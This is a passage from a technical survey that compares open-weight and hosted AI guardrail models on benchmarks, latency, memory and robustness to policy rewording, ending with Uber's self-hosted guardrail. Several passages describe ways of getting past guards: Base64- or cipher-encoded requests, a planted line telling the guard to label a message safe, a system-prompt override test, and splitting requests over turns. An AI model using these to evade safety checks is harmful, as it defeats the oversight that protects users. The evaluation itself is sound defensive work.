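| ShieldGemma | 2B and 9B | 49.4% and 60.5% | 53.9% and 59.0% |

The larger model did better in every row, although the gain on prompts ranged from almost nothing for YuFeng-XGuard to 25 points for Llama Guard 3. In Microsoft's test, however, the 1B Llama Guard 3 had half the miss rate of the 8B. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tests used different prompts and Microsoft reported recall and false alarms separately.

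Larger Qwen3Guard models were also better at detecting disguised prompts. When attackers encoded a request with a simple cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, F1 was 2.4% for the 0.6B model, 24.8% for the 4B and 43.5% for the 8B. PolyGuard hardly improved with size on this attack, and none of the 18 guards handled it well.

*TRACE* identifies the base model as another key factor, because guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally beat those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The Qwen-based guards also had far more training data, with 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, compared with 10,500 for ShieldGemma. The test may also favour them slightly, since one of the three language models that voted on the labels was a Qwen model. Nearly all the safe and unsafe prompts come from two different datasets, one of real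 chats and one of deliberate attacks, so a guard could score better by recognising the style of each.

ShieldGemma's scores look suspicious for a different reason. In *TRACE*, the 2B version had an F1 of 49.4% on prompts and higher recall than precision, so fewer than half of its flags can have been correct. Flagging prompts at random would have done better. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the same model had the highest precision of all fourteen. It seems more likely that one team prompted the model incorrectly than that its behaviour really differed this much between the tests.

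Other results suggest that larger models often score only slightly higher than smaller ones in the same family. GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives average F1 scores over English and four other languages. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 scored 84.3% with 2 billion parameters and 86.4% with 8 billion. Llama Guard 3 had a larger gap, with 70.8% at 1B and 78.3% at 8B, but ShieldGemma scored 71.2% at 2B and 70.9% at 9B.

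*UniGuard* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. Its developers gave Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters the same extra training, then tested them on kinds of input not used in training. The 4B model was slightly better than the 0.6B on two tests and about equal on a third, and the 8B did not consistently beat the 4B. The developers attribute most of the improvement to the structure of the training data.

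New designs have narrowed the gap further. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on prompts, against models 23 to 90 times its size. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers two guards from the company Astroware AI. The smaller one, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9% on seven prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best rival open guard, which has 7 billion parameters, and 70% for a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Both sets of results come from the guards' own developers.

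HaloGuard's developers trained it on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as an attack and a question about defending against it. This may explain its good scores on difficult safe prompts. The developers also reviewed 1,420 of its failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were errors in the benchmarks' labels. But they judged the cases by HaloGuard's own rules, so some of these label errors may instead be disagreements about policy.

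The evidence suggests that differences between guards from different developers depend more on training and policy than on size. Within a family, a larger model usually helps, especially with long reasoning and disguised text, or when the small version is weak.

### A comparison with ordinary prompts

A 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, avoids the main weakness of Harsh and colleagues' test. It used 7,232 prompts written for AI assistants: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Each set contains both safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest's safe prompts contain words that often appear in dangerous requests, so guards that react to vocabulary alone will wrongly flag them.

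The testers ran each model as its developer documents and published the prompts they used. Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and some of NVIDIA's guards received the text through their built-in templates. Gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma need a policy, so the testers wrote a broad one for each and used it unchanged on all three datasets. These policies explicitly allow harmless mentions of sensitive topics in news, fiction or education. ShieldGemma's policy covered more kinds of harm than the four the model was designed for, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

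Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity side by side and does not name an overall winner. Its headline figure is the average F1 over the three datasets, weighted equally, so one XSTest prompt counts roughly eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. ToxicChat's low share of toxic prompts lowers F1 on that dataset, even for a good guard.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports scores on two of the same datasets, and they show that an average can hide large differences between datasets. The 27B ShieldGemma had the second-highest F1 of eight rival guards on ToxicChat, with 72.9%, and the lowest on WildGuardTest, with 54.3%. Llama Guard 4 scored 51.3% on ToxicChat and 73.0% on WildGuardTest, and the 4B Qwen3Guard scored 69.5% and 85.6%. A site's choice between ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 could depend on which of these datasets its traffic resembles.

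A guard with a high F1 can also raise many false alarms. In *Nemotron Content Safety*, Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 88.8% for NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guard on WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. But the guard also flagged 26% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Most users rarely write such prompts, but staff at a hospital, police force or security team may write them every day.

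Artificial Analysis measured speed by timing each model on 450 prompts, sent one at a time after 20 warm-up requests. All the models ran on Nvidia B200-class GPUs, which are powerful data-centre processors, except OpenAI's moderation service, which the testers could reach only over the internet. This is a fair way to compare the models' basic speed, but a local site with an older GPU and several users at once will have longer response times, and the models may rank differently there.

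NVIDIA makes several of the guards in the comparison, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The published prompts make it easier for others to repeat the tests.

### Languages other than English

Harsh and colleagues tested only English. GuardBench also has German, French, Italian and Spanish versions of its prompts, more than 30,000 in each language. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places when the public ranking opened, although IBM had trained them only on English data. IBM attributes this result to the multilingual ability of the underlying language model.

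Guards trained on English vary in how well they handle other languages. On GuardBench, the 8B Granite Guardian 3.1 scored 90.1% on English prompts and between 84.8% and 86.4% in the other languages. MD-Judge fell from 86.1% in English to between 66.4% and 72.1% in the others. A guard that scores nearly as well as Granite in English could therefore be a poor choice for an office that works in German or Italian.

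In *TRACE*, by contrast, 17 of the 18 guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Even WildGuard did slightly better, with 86.7% against 86.3%. The Chinese prompts were probably easier, since it seems unlikely that nearly all these models understand Chinese better than English. *CHILLGuard* (2026) introduced a finer-grained Chinese test, on which the small Qwen3Guard (0.6B) did much worse. Its average F1 on the test's first group of harms was 76.4% in strict mode and 49.1% in loose mode.

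The third label matters in many other languages too. Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset derived from RealToxicityPrompts. Across the reported language groups, the 4B model's F1 on prompts ranged from 73.8% to 91.6% in strict mode and from 40.5% to 74.7% in loose mode.

The better mode can depend on whether the model is classifying prompts or responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports RTP-LX scores for the 0.6B Qwen3Guard in both modes. Strict mode scored higher on prompts (75.5% to 41.7%), but loose mode scored higher on responses (82.6% to 79.9%). Alibaba's averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers, so those averages overstate what a single setting can achieve.

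Languages with little training data are harder still. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guards in African languages and found that every model family scored highest in English. The paper calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not transfer to lower-resource languages. Gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97.3% in English on that test, but this is weak evidence of how it would do in, for example, Hausa or Yoruba.

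### Choosing a guard from a ranking

A guard's score depends on its policy, its settings and the test as well as on the model. Gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 38.0% in Harsh and colleagues' comparison, 87.0% on the prompts in *TRACE* and 97.3% in the English part of *UbuntuGuard*. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, it slightly outperformed the company's gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once.

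An operator can still use rankings to make a shortlist, by ruling out guards that miss blatantly harmful requests, as EthicalEye does, and checking which guards work well in the languages a site needs. The operator should then read each candidate's list of categories, because a guard with no rule against harassment is a poor fit for a workplace that wants to detect it. With Qwen3Guard, the operator also has to decide in advance how to handle content labelled controversial.

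The next step is to run the candidates on the site's own messages. If a guard flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which is precise enough to plan how many alarms staff will have to review. Where the models produce usable scores, the operator can set their thresholds so that each raises the same number of false alarms, then compare how many harmful examples each catches. If the site tests each guard on a separate set, it needs roughly 540 harmful examples per guard for a good chance of telling a recall of 84% from one of 77%, the gap between Harsh and colleagues' top two models. Testing both guards on the same examples usually reduces that number.

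When two models score similarly, memory may decide which one to use. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3Guard's weights take up about 1.2 GB in the 0.6B version and 16 GB in the 8B version. The larger version's F1 was three points higher on *TRACE*'s prompts. A site that screens short questions on a shared GPU might reasonably keep the small model and leave the memory to the assistant. A site that has to check long reasoning or expects users to disguise their requests has more reason to use the larger one.

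## OpenAI's open-weight safeguard models against its frontier model

OpenAI released two open-weight guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, in October 2025 and compared them with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of its leading model at the time. Both scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's own test, which applies several policies at once, and slightly lower on real chatbot prompts. Few developers have published such a direct comparison between a frontier model and a guard model that organisations can host themselves.

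GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, and several smaller guard models that accept a written policy have appeared since. Small models also perform close to large ones in the newer comparisons, but most of these comparisons come from the small models' developers.

### How the models apply a policy

Suppose a review site wants to remove fake reviews. It writes a policy that defines a fake review and sends the policy to the model with each review. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label. If the model flags too many honest reviews, the site can edit the policy and try again without retraining the model.

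OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this reasoning approach with traditional classifiers, which developers train on thousands of labelled examples. These classifiers infer the rule from the examples without receiving the policy, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, and developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

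The two models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They process only text, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding labels that matched those of human experts.

Reviewers can read the model's reasoning but cannot rely on it to describe the policy accurately. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy.

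The same evaluation suggests that the safeguard models are worse than the original gpt-oss models at following a system message when a user message contradicts it. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" and the user message tried to make it say it. Gpt-oss-20b resisted 63.9% of these attempts and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b only 51.2%. For the larger pair of models, the rate fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it advises against for the safeguard models. But a guard also processes text from people who want to get past it, and one of them could add a line telling the guard to label the message safe. OpenAI's evaluation includes no results for that attack, so a site should test it before relying on the model.

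### The results against GPT-5

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

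The accuracy figures in the first column look low because OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. For example, if a message violates the rules on threats and on hate speech, a model that flags both but wrongly adds harassment gets no credit for that message.

Under this rule, even small error rates lower the score sharply. A model that is right 92% of the time under each of ten policies would get all ten right on only about 43% of texts, if its errors were independent. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so we cannot calculate the accuracy per policy from the score. The score also does not separate missed violations from false alarms, which most operators weigh differently.

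The 20B model scored only 0.4 points higher than gpt-5-thinking, so it is safer to say that it matched gpt-5-thinking on this task than that it did better. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of texts, each set would need about 118,000 texts for a gap of that size to be statistically significant. The 120B model's lead of 3.1 points would need about 2,000 per set. Testing both models on the same texts usually lowers these numbers, but OpenAI does not report how many texts it used.

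Fine-tuning made much more difference than model size. It added 11.5 points to the 20B model and 13.8 to the 120B model, whereas moving from the smaller to the larger fine-tuned model added only 2.7. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with OpenAI's way of writing policies and labelling texts, so a hospital or bank with its own rules might see a smaller benefit.

On the moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022, the safeguard models again scored higher than gpt-5-thinking, and even the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for this test and adapted one of them to reflect later changes. On ToxicChat, it used a short handwritten prompt instead, and gpt-5-thinking scored 1.1 points higher than the 20B safeguard model and 1.7 higher than the 120B one. This may be because a large general model is better at filling the gaps in a short policy, but the two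 tests also use different texts, so this is only a guess.

These results are much better than the 24.9% recall of the same 20B model in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. OpenAI knew how to write policies for its own model, a skill other operators will have to learn.

### The cost of reasoning

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than the safeguard models, and suggests training one for more complex risks. That advice is hard to follow for an organisation whose private data contain only a few dozen known violations.

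The other limit is the time and computing power that reasoning takes. OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner only on some content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content for it to review. In some cases the company runs the review in the background, so the user doesn't wait, and intervenes if it finds unsafe content. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

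*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens and how much time gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used per check at different reasoning settings on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. At low effort, the model wrote about 199 tokens and took 8.1 seconds. At medium effort it took 22.1 seconds, and at high effort it wrote about 1,600 tokens and took 63 seconds. Its speed of about 25 tokens per second is slow for that hardware, so a better-tuned server would probably cut all three times, but high effort would still use about eight times as many tokens as low effort.

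The extra reasoning did not improve detection in this test. Average F1 over six datasets was 90.5% at low effort, 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high. A possible reason for the drop is that some long answers hit an output limit before the model reached its verdict. High effort can still work well. Mistral's researchers used it in *Shieldstral*, and the model tied for the highest average score. An operator should therefore start at low effort and check whether a higher setting improves the verdicts on local data.

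### Shieldstral and AdaGuard

Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and generates no reasoning. It averaged an F1 of 84.9% on the text benchmarks in *Shieldstral*, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* lists a single 16 GB GPU as the hardware requirement. OpenAI gives the same minimum for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's file fills nearly all of that memory. Shieldstral's weights need only about 6 GB at 16 bits, which leaves the rest for working memory or other models.

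Most of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training examples come from public datasets with conflicting definitions of harm. Mistral's researchers turned each label into the answer to a yes-or-no question. They also paired the same harmful text with different questions, so that the model had to learn which rule a text breaks, not just whether it is harmful. For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one.

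They then tested the model on 52 detailed categories of harm, designed separately from the training categories. In one pair of texts, the first describes physical violence and the second describes kidnapping. The guard has to decide whether each text describes deliberate physical harm. Both are about crimes, but the correct answer is yes only for the first.

Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 94.1% on this test and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. Shieldstral's developers built the test using a method similar to the one behind part of the model's training data, so it probably favoured Shieldstral. The larger reasoning model still scored higher, which is fairly good evidence that reasoning or size helps with unfamiliar rules. Whether a 2.8-point gain justifies generating hundreds of tokens per check depends on the site.

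F1 makes these scores look a little better than they are. Before any safety training, Shieldstral's base model answered "no" to every item in the validation set, a similar set used during development, and was right 37.8% of the time. About 62% of the items must therefore be violations, so a guard that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 76.7%. After training on public data alone, the model had a lower F1 of 61.1%, and its accuracy of 62.7% was hardly better than that of always answering "yes".

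The rewritten examples raised accuracy to 77.6%, but the guard still wrongly flagged about half of the texts that broke only a related rule. Mistral's researchers then blended the weights of three versions of the model: 60% from the one trained on all the text data, 30% from the one trained only on public data and 10% from the general Ministral model. This cut that share to about one in eight and raised accuracy to 86.1%, although recall fell from 95.0% to 85.7%.

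The test used one short question per category. An organisation's policy may run to several pages, with definitions and exceptions, and Shieldstral's score is weak evidence of how the model would handle such a policy.

AdaGuard, from the American bank Capital One, takes a list of policies and gives a separate verdict on each. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built the main version on Gemma4-E4B, a Google model they describe as having 4 billion parameters. The operator can turn reasoning off, turn it on for every policy, or let the model reason only about the policies it rates as difficult.

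The researchers taught the model when to reason by comparing its verdicts with and without reasoning during training. It earned the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct one wrong. By the end of training, reasoning had corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and turned about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

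| Model and setting | F1 on changing policies | Average F1, six tests | Tokens written | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 89.3% | 116 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when difficult | 88.2% | 90.3% | 669 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2% | 89.7% | 1,069 | 11.6 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 121 | 3.9 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 90.5% | 199 | 8.1 s |

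AdaGuard came within 0.6 points of Gemma-4-26B on the changing policies, so a small trained guard can nearly match a general model several times its size. Kazemi Rad and colleagues class Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b as frontier models, but both are open models that fit on a single large GPU, so the result doesn't show how AdaGuard compares with the leading hosted models.

Gemma-4-26B was also faster than AdaGuard with reasoning, because it generated far fewer tokens. Without reasoning, AdaGuard was faster, but it scored 2.2 points lower on the changing policies. AdaGuard's main practical advantage is that it needs less memory. At 16 bits, its 4 billion parameters take up about 8 GB, while the weights of Gemma-4-26B take up about 52 GB. A site with enough memory for the larger model may have little reason to choose AdaGuard, unless it needs the fastest possible check.

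The researchers kept the 20 categories in the changing policies out of training, but they generated the policies and labels with the same process as the training data. They say the next step is to test on policies from real organisations. AdaGuard's F1 was 90.0% on easy policies but 63.5% on difficult ones. These figures come from scoring each policy separately, which is stricter than the scoring used in the table. An operator would probably want people to review the difficult cases.

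### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have offered what they call decision models. These accept text and questions like an ordinary language model, but according to Ponak and colleagues, the models return scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a response. Shieldstral works in much the same way, taking one yes-or-no question per request.

TypeSafe AI's Jev made the format popular. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes its three types of question. A yes-or-no question returns a number between 0 and 1, a choice question returns a probability for each option, and a rating question returns a position on a scale the user defines. A developer can send many questions about one document, and Jev evaluates them in parallel, so ten should take about as long as one. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

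*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the guardrails of the software company Red Hat on safety, cost and latency. An organisation that has to keep its data on site can't use Jev, whatever its price and speed, because it is available only through TypeSafe's servers.

Two open-weight decision models can run locally. Ponak and colleagues say PolicyLM is fast enough to apply an operator's own rules to live chat. They add that chat services had long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write their answers take seconds per check.

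The other is CoPE-B-S1, from the moderation company Zentropi. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that when an ordinary language model checks several policies in one prompt, its verdict on one can influence its verdict on the next. Checking each policy separately avoids this, but ten policies then take ten requests. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent within a single pass. Its server software also processes a long policy once and reuses the result for later messages.

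Zentropi recommends repeating low-confidence decisions one at a time before taking a sensitive action, which suggests that answers still influence each other somewhat. It also points out that content differs between platforms, so no single calibration suits every site. A threshold of 0.8 that works well on a gaming forum may be too high or too low for a hospital's internal assistant.

### Small models against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6

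Zentropi has published two comparisons with hosted frontier models from 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, which documents an earlier model, reports average precision, recall and F1 over several categories of harmful content.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 81% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76% | 90% | 67% |
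| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 88% | 68% |

CoPE-B-A4B has the highest F1 in this table, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the harmful content. For every 100 violations, GPT-5.4 would catch about five more than CoPE-B-A4B and raise about 13 more false alarms. An operator who considers a missed violation at least three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer GPT-5.4. The comparison also depends on each model's threshold for flagging content, and a hosted model might do better if prompted to be less strict.

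Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b ranked below gpt-oss-120b in Zentropi's full list, although it had easily beaten that model in OpenAI's tests. Its advantage may therefore not extend to other people's policies.

The "A4B" in CoPE-B-A4B normally means that a mixture-of-experts model uses 4 billion parameters per token. The whole model can be much larger, as it is with Gemma-4-26B, which uses the same notation, so a site would need to check the file size to know whether CoPE-B-A4B fits on its GPU.

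The second comparison measures policy steerability, Zentropi's term for how closely a model follows the rules it receives. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 0.777, CoPE-B-S1 at 0.766, gpt-oss-120b at 0.724, Jev at 0.622 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.516. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, as expected for a model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms.

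CoPE-B-A4B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on harmful content, but its steerability score was much lower, at 0.634. This looks like the problem Ponak warned about, where a model applies judgement learned in training that happens to match the tester's rules. An organisation with unusual rules should give more weight to steerability than to ordinary F1.

Claude Opus 4.6's low score is surprising for such a capable model. What it learned about harm in training may be hard to override, or the test's prompt may not suit it. As Artificial Analysis notes, there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models, so each developer can choose the policies, prompts and texts for its own tests. Zentropi sells moderation services and trains its models for the skill it measures here.

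These comparisons suggest that a small or medium-sized open model can come close to a hosted frontier model at labelling short texts under a clear policy. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer at the frontier, and the newest models may have widened the gap. Good open guards now differ from one another as much as they differ from the hosted models, which may be the more useful finding for a site that cannot send its data out.

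### Do verdicts change when someone rewords the policy?

The verdicts of guards that accept a written policy may depend on a rule's wording as well as its meaning, a weakness that fixed classifiers avoid. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on general models judging AI agents. Each judge received a policy and a record of an agent's actions, then labelled the record safe or unsafe.

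All five judges were remotely hosted models, and none was a dedicated guard model. Four were small, low-cost models of the kind developers use for automated checks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the frontier model used for comparison.

The researchers made eight calls for each record. Three used the same policy text, to measure how often the verdict changed even though the policy hadn't. The other five used rewritten versions. Three rewrites kept the meaning but changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. The other two changed the emphasis slightly, for example by turning "must not" into "should avoid". The researchers counted a rewrite as equivalent only if three people agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning.

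They then subtracted the rate of verdict changes between identical calls from the rate after an equivalent rewrite. The difference, which they call excess flips, estimates the effect of wording alone. In a separate test on 200 records per judge, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Records | Changes between identical calls | Excess flips after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
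|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning had a statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its usual variation. Weng and colleagues report this as the maximum, but their results also show 10.4% for Gemini after changes to sentence structure. At DeepSeek's average of 3.5%, rewording would change about 350 verdicts in 10,000.

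Human labels differed between strict and lenient standards for half of the main set's records, compared with about a tenth in the dataset they came from. That could exaggerate the problem, but the effect remained among clear cases alone, with excess flips of between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four small judges.

When the policy switched from strict to lenient, almost every verdict that changed went from unsafe to safe, so the judges respond to what a policy means. The switch changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while rewrites that kept the policy's meaning changed at most about 10% beyond normal variation. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

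GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips, which suggests that more capable models handle rewording better, although one model is limited evidence. The researchers still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. However, random changes would give a share of about 30%, because three of the five rewrites were equivalent and about half the records were clear. The researchers' overall reliability score depends almost entirely on this share, so the higher score for GPT-5.4-mini (0.70, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol) is weak evidence that the smaller model is more reliable.

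GPT-5.6 Sol's variation between identical calls matters more in practice. The model gave different verdicts in 6.3% of comparisons between calls with the same policy and record, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. An organisation that hosts its own guard can keep the model version and software unchanged, which removes some possible causes of such variation.

In the tests, adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number or a note about a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Gemini also returned badly formatted answers for 153 equivalent rewrites, and counting these as changed verdicts would raise its excess flips from 7.6% to 26.6%. A guardrail that receives such an answer has no verdict, so it must allow or block the content by default. Models that return only scores, such as Shieldstral and CoPE-B-S1, avoid this problem.

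Nobody has published the same test for Shieldstral, AdaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Shieldstral's developers varied the wording of questions and instructions during training, which should help, but did not report how often its verdicts change after a rewrite. Results from one policy also may not apply to another. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four small judges under the main policy and the most under a second one.

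Weng and colleagues released their code, so a site can run the test on its own guard and policy. With 200 records, the test would take 1,600 calls and have about an 80% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 7%; detecting smaller effects takes more records. The site should keep the exact text of its policy under version control and repeat the test after each edit, even one that only moves an exception.

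## Uber's self-hosted guardrail and its time limit

Uber runs its own guardrail because hosted models were too slow. The guardrail checks each message to a customer-facing AI agent and each reply, and Uber wants 90% of these checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) explain how they met this limit with an open-weight model on Uber's own GPUs.

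The time limit ruled out a model that let through about half as many attacks as the one Uber chose. However, when the engineers gave the chosen model a list of the requests each agent should accept, the share of forbidden messages it let through fell from 25.0% to 4.7% on their own benchmark.

### Does the request fit the agent's job?

Most of the guard models in earlier sections look for harmful content, but Uber's guardrail also checks whether a message fits the agent's purpose. A ride-booking assistant should not give medical advice, for example, even if the advice is harmless. Each agent has its own lists of allowed and forbidden requests and replies, and its owner decides whether to block harmless off-topic questions.

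Pal and colleagues considered four ways to enforce these lists. Comparing each message with stored examples was fastest but handled new kinds of request poorly. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on others. Combining stored examples with a language model was accurate but harder to maintain. They chose the fourth method, a judge, which is a general language model with a written policy, because one model can serve every agent. They published only ratings such as "high" and "medium" for the four methods, so the size of the differences is unclear.

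The guardrail defends against an outside user who can only type messages. It doesn't inspect the actions an agent takes between the request and the reply, and the engineers didn't test it against hostile instructions hidden in documents. It checks each message separately, so an attacker might get past it by spreading a request over several turns.

### Why Uber rejected hosted models

Both checks can delay the user, because the agent can't start until the input check finishes and the user can't see the reply until the output check finishes. Uber allows the guardrail a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, which is under 100 ms for each check.

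The engineers tried closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept those models from meeting the limit consistently. The engineers did not publish the delays or any accuracy figures, so we can't tell how much detection accuracy Uber gave up by rejecting the closed models. Artificial Analysis warns that a real-time deadline can rule out the strongest guardrail models.

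Running a model in-house let the engineers choose the hardware and control what stays in memory. They compared five open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series on requests to one of Uber's agents. The legitimate requests came in three sets: the most frequent ones, a random sample and a broader collection.

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Generic attacks approved | Median latency |
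|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit (deployed) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, was the fastest and let through fewer generic attacks than the deployed model. It failed because it blocked 33% to 51% of legitimate requests, which would make almost any assistant unusable.

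The deployed model let through 15% of generic attacks, more than any of the other models. Qwen3-VL-30B let through 7%, but Pal and colleagues rejected it because its median latency was over the limit. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, and legitimate requests were approved at the rates measured in the random sample, Qwen3-VL-30B would stop about eight more attacks than the deployed model and block about 300 more legitimate requests, or 37 for each extra attack stopped. Uber might therefore have preferred the deployed model even without a time limit, but a site where a successful attack does serious damage might prefer Qwen3-VL-30B.

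### Was the stricter model really too slow?

The deployed model is fast for its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight of them per token, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team lists 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. This fits the table, where the deployed model's latency is close to that of the 3-billion-parameter model and much lower than that of the models with 7 or 8 billion.

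Pal and colleagues attribute the deployed model's speed advantage over Qwen3-VL-30B to the same design. But the only 30-billion-parameter model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is also a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. The number format may explain more of the difference, since the engineers label the deployed model as 8-bit but not Qwen3-VL-30B. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-VL-30B, the stricter model, might have been faster.

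The comparison also reports median latencies, whereas Uber's limit applies to the 90th percentile (P90). The deployed model's median was 95 ms, so its P90 could easily have exceeded the limit in that test. It comfortably met the limit on Uber's production servers, where its P90 was about 61 ms or less. If those servers sped up Qwen3-VL-30B in the same proportion, its P90 would be about 96 ms, just within the limit. Pal and colleagues do not report testing Qwen3-VL-30B on those servers.

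### How Uber made the checks fast

Uber runs the model with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests among GPUs. A check has four steps:

1. A front end on ordinary processors (CPUs) receives the request. The system rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches a GPU.
2. A router chooses a GPU worker. NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* explains that the router considers how busy each worker is and how much of the prompt it has already processed.
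3. The worker reuses its stored results for the policy and processes only the new message.
4. The worker outputs one token, which means either "allow" or "block".

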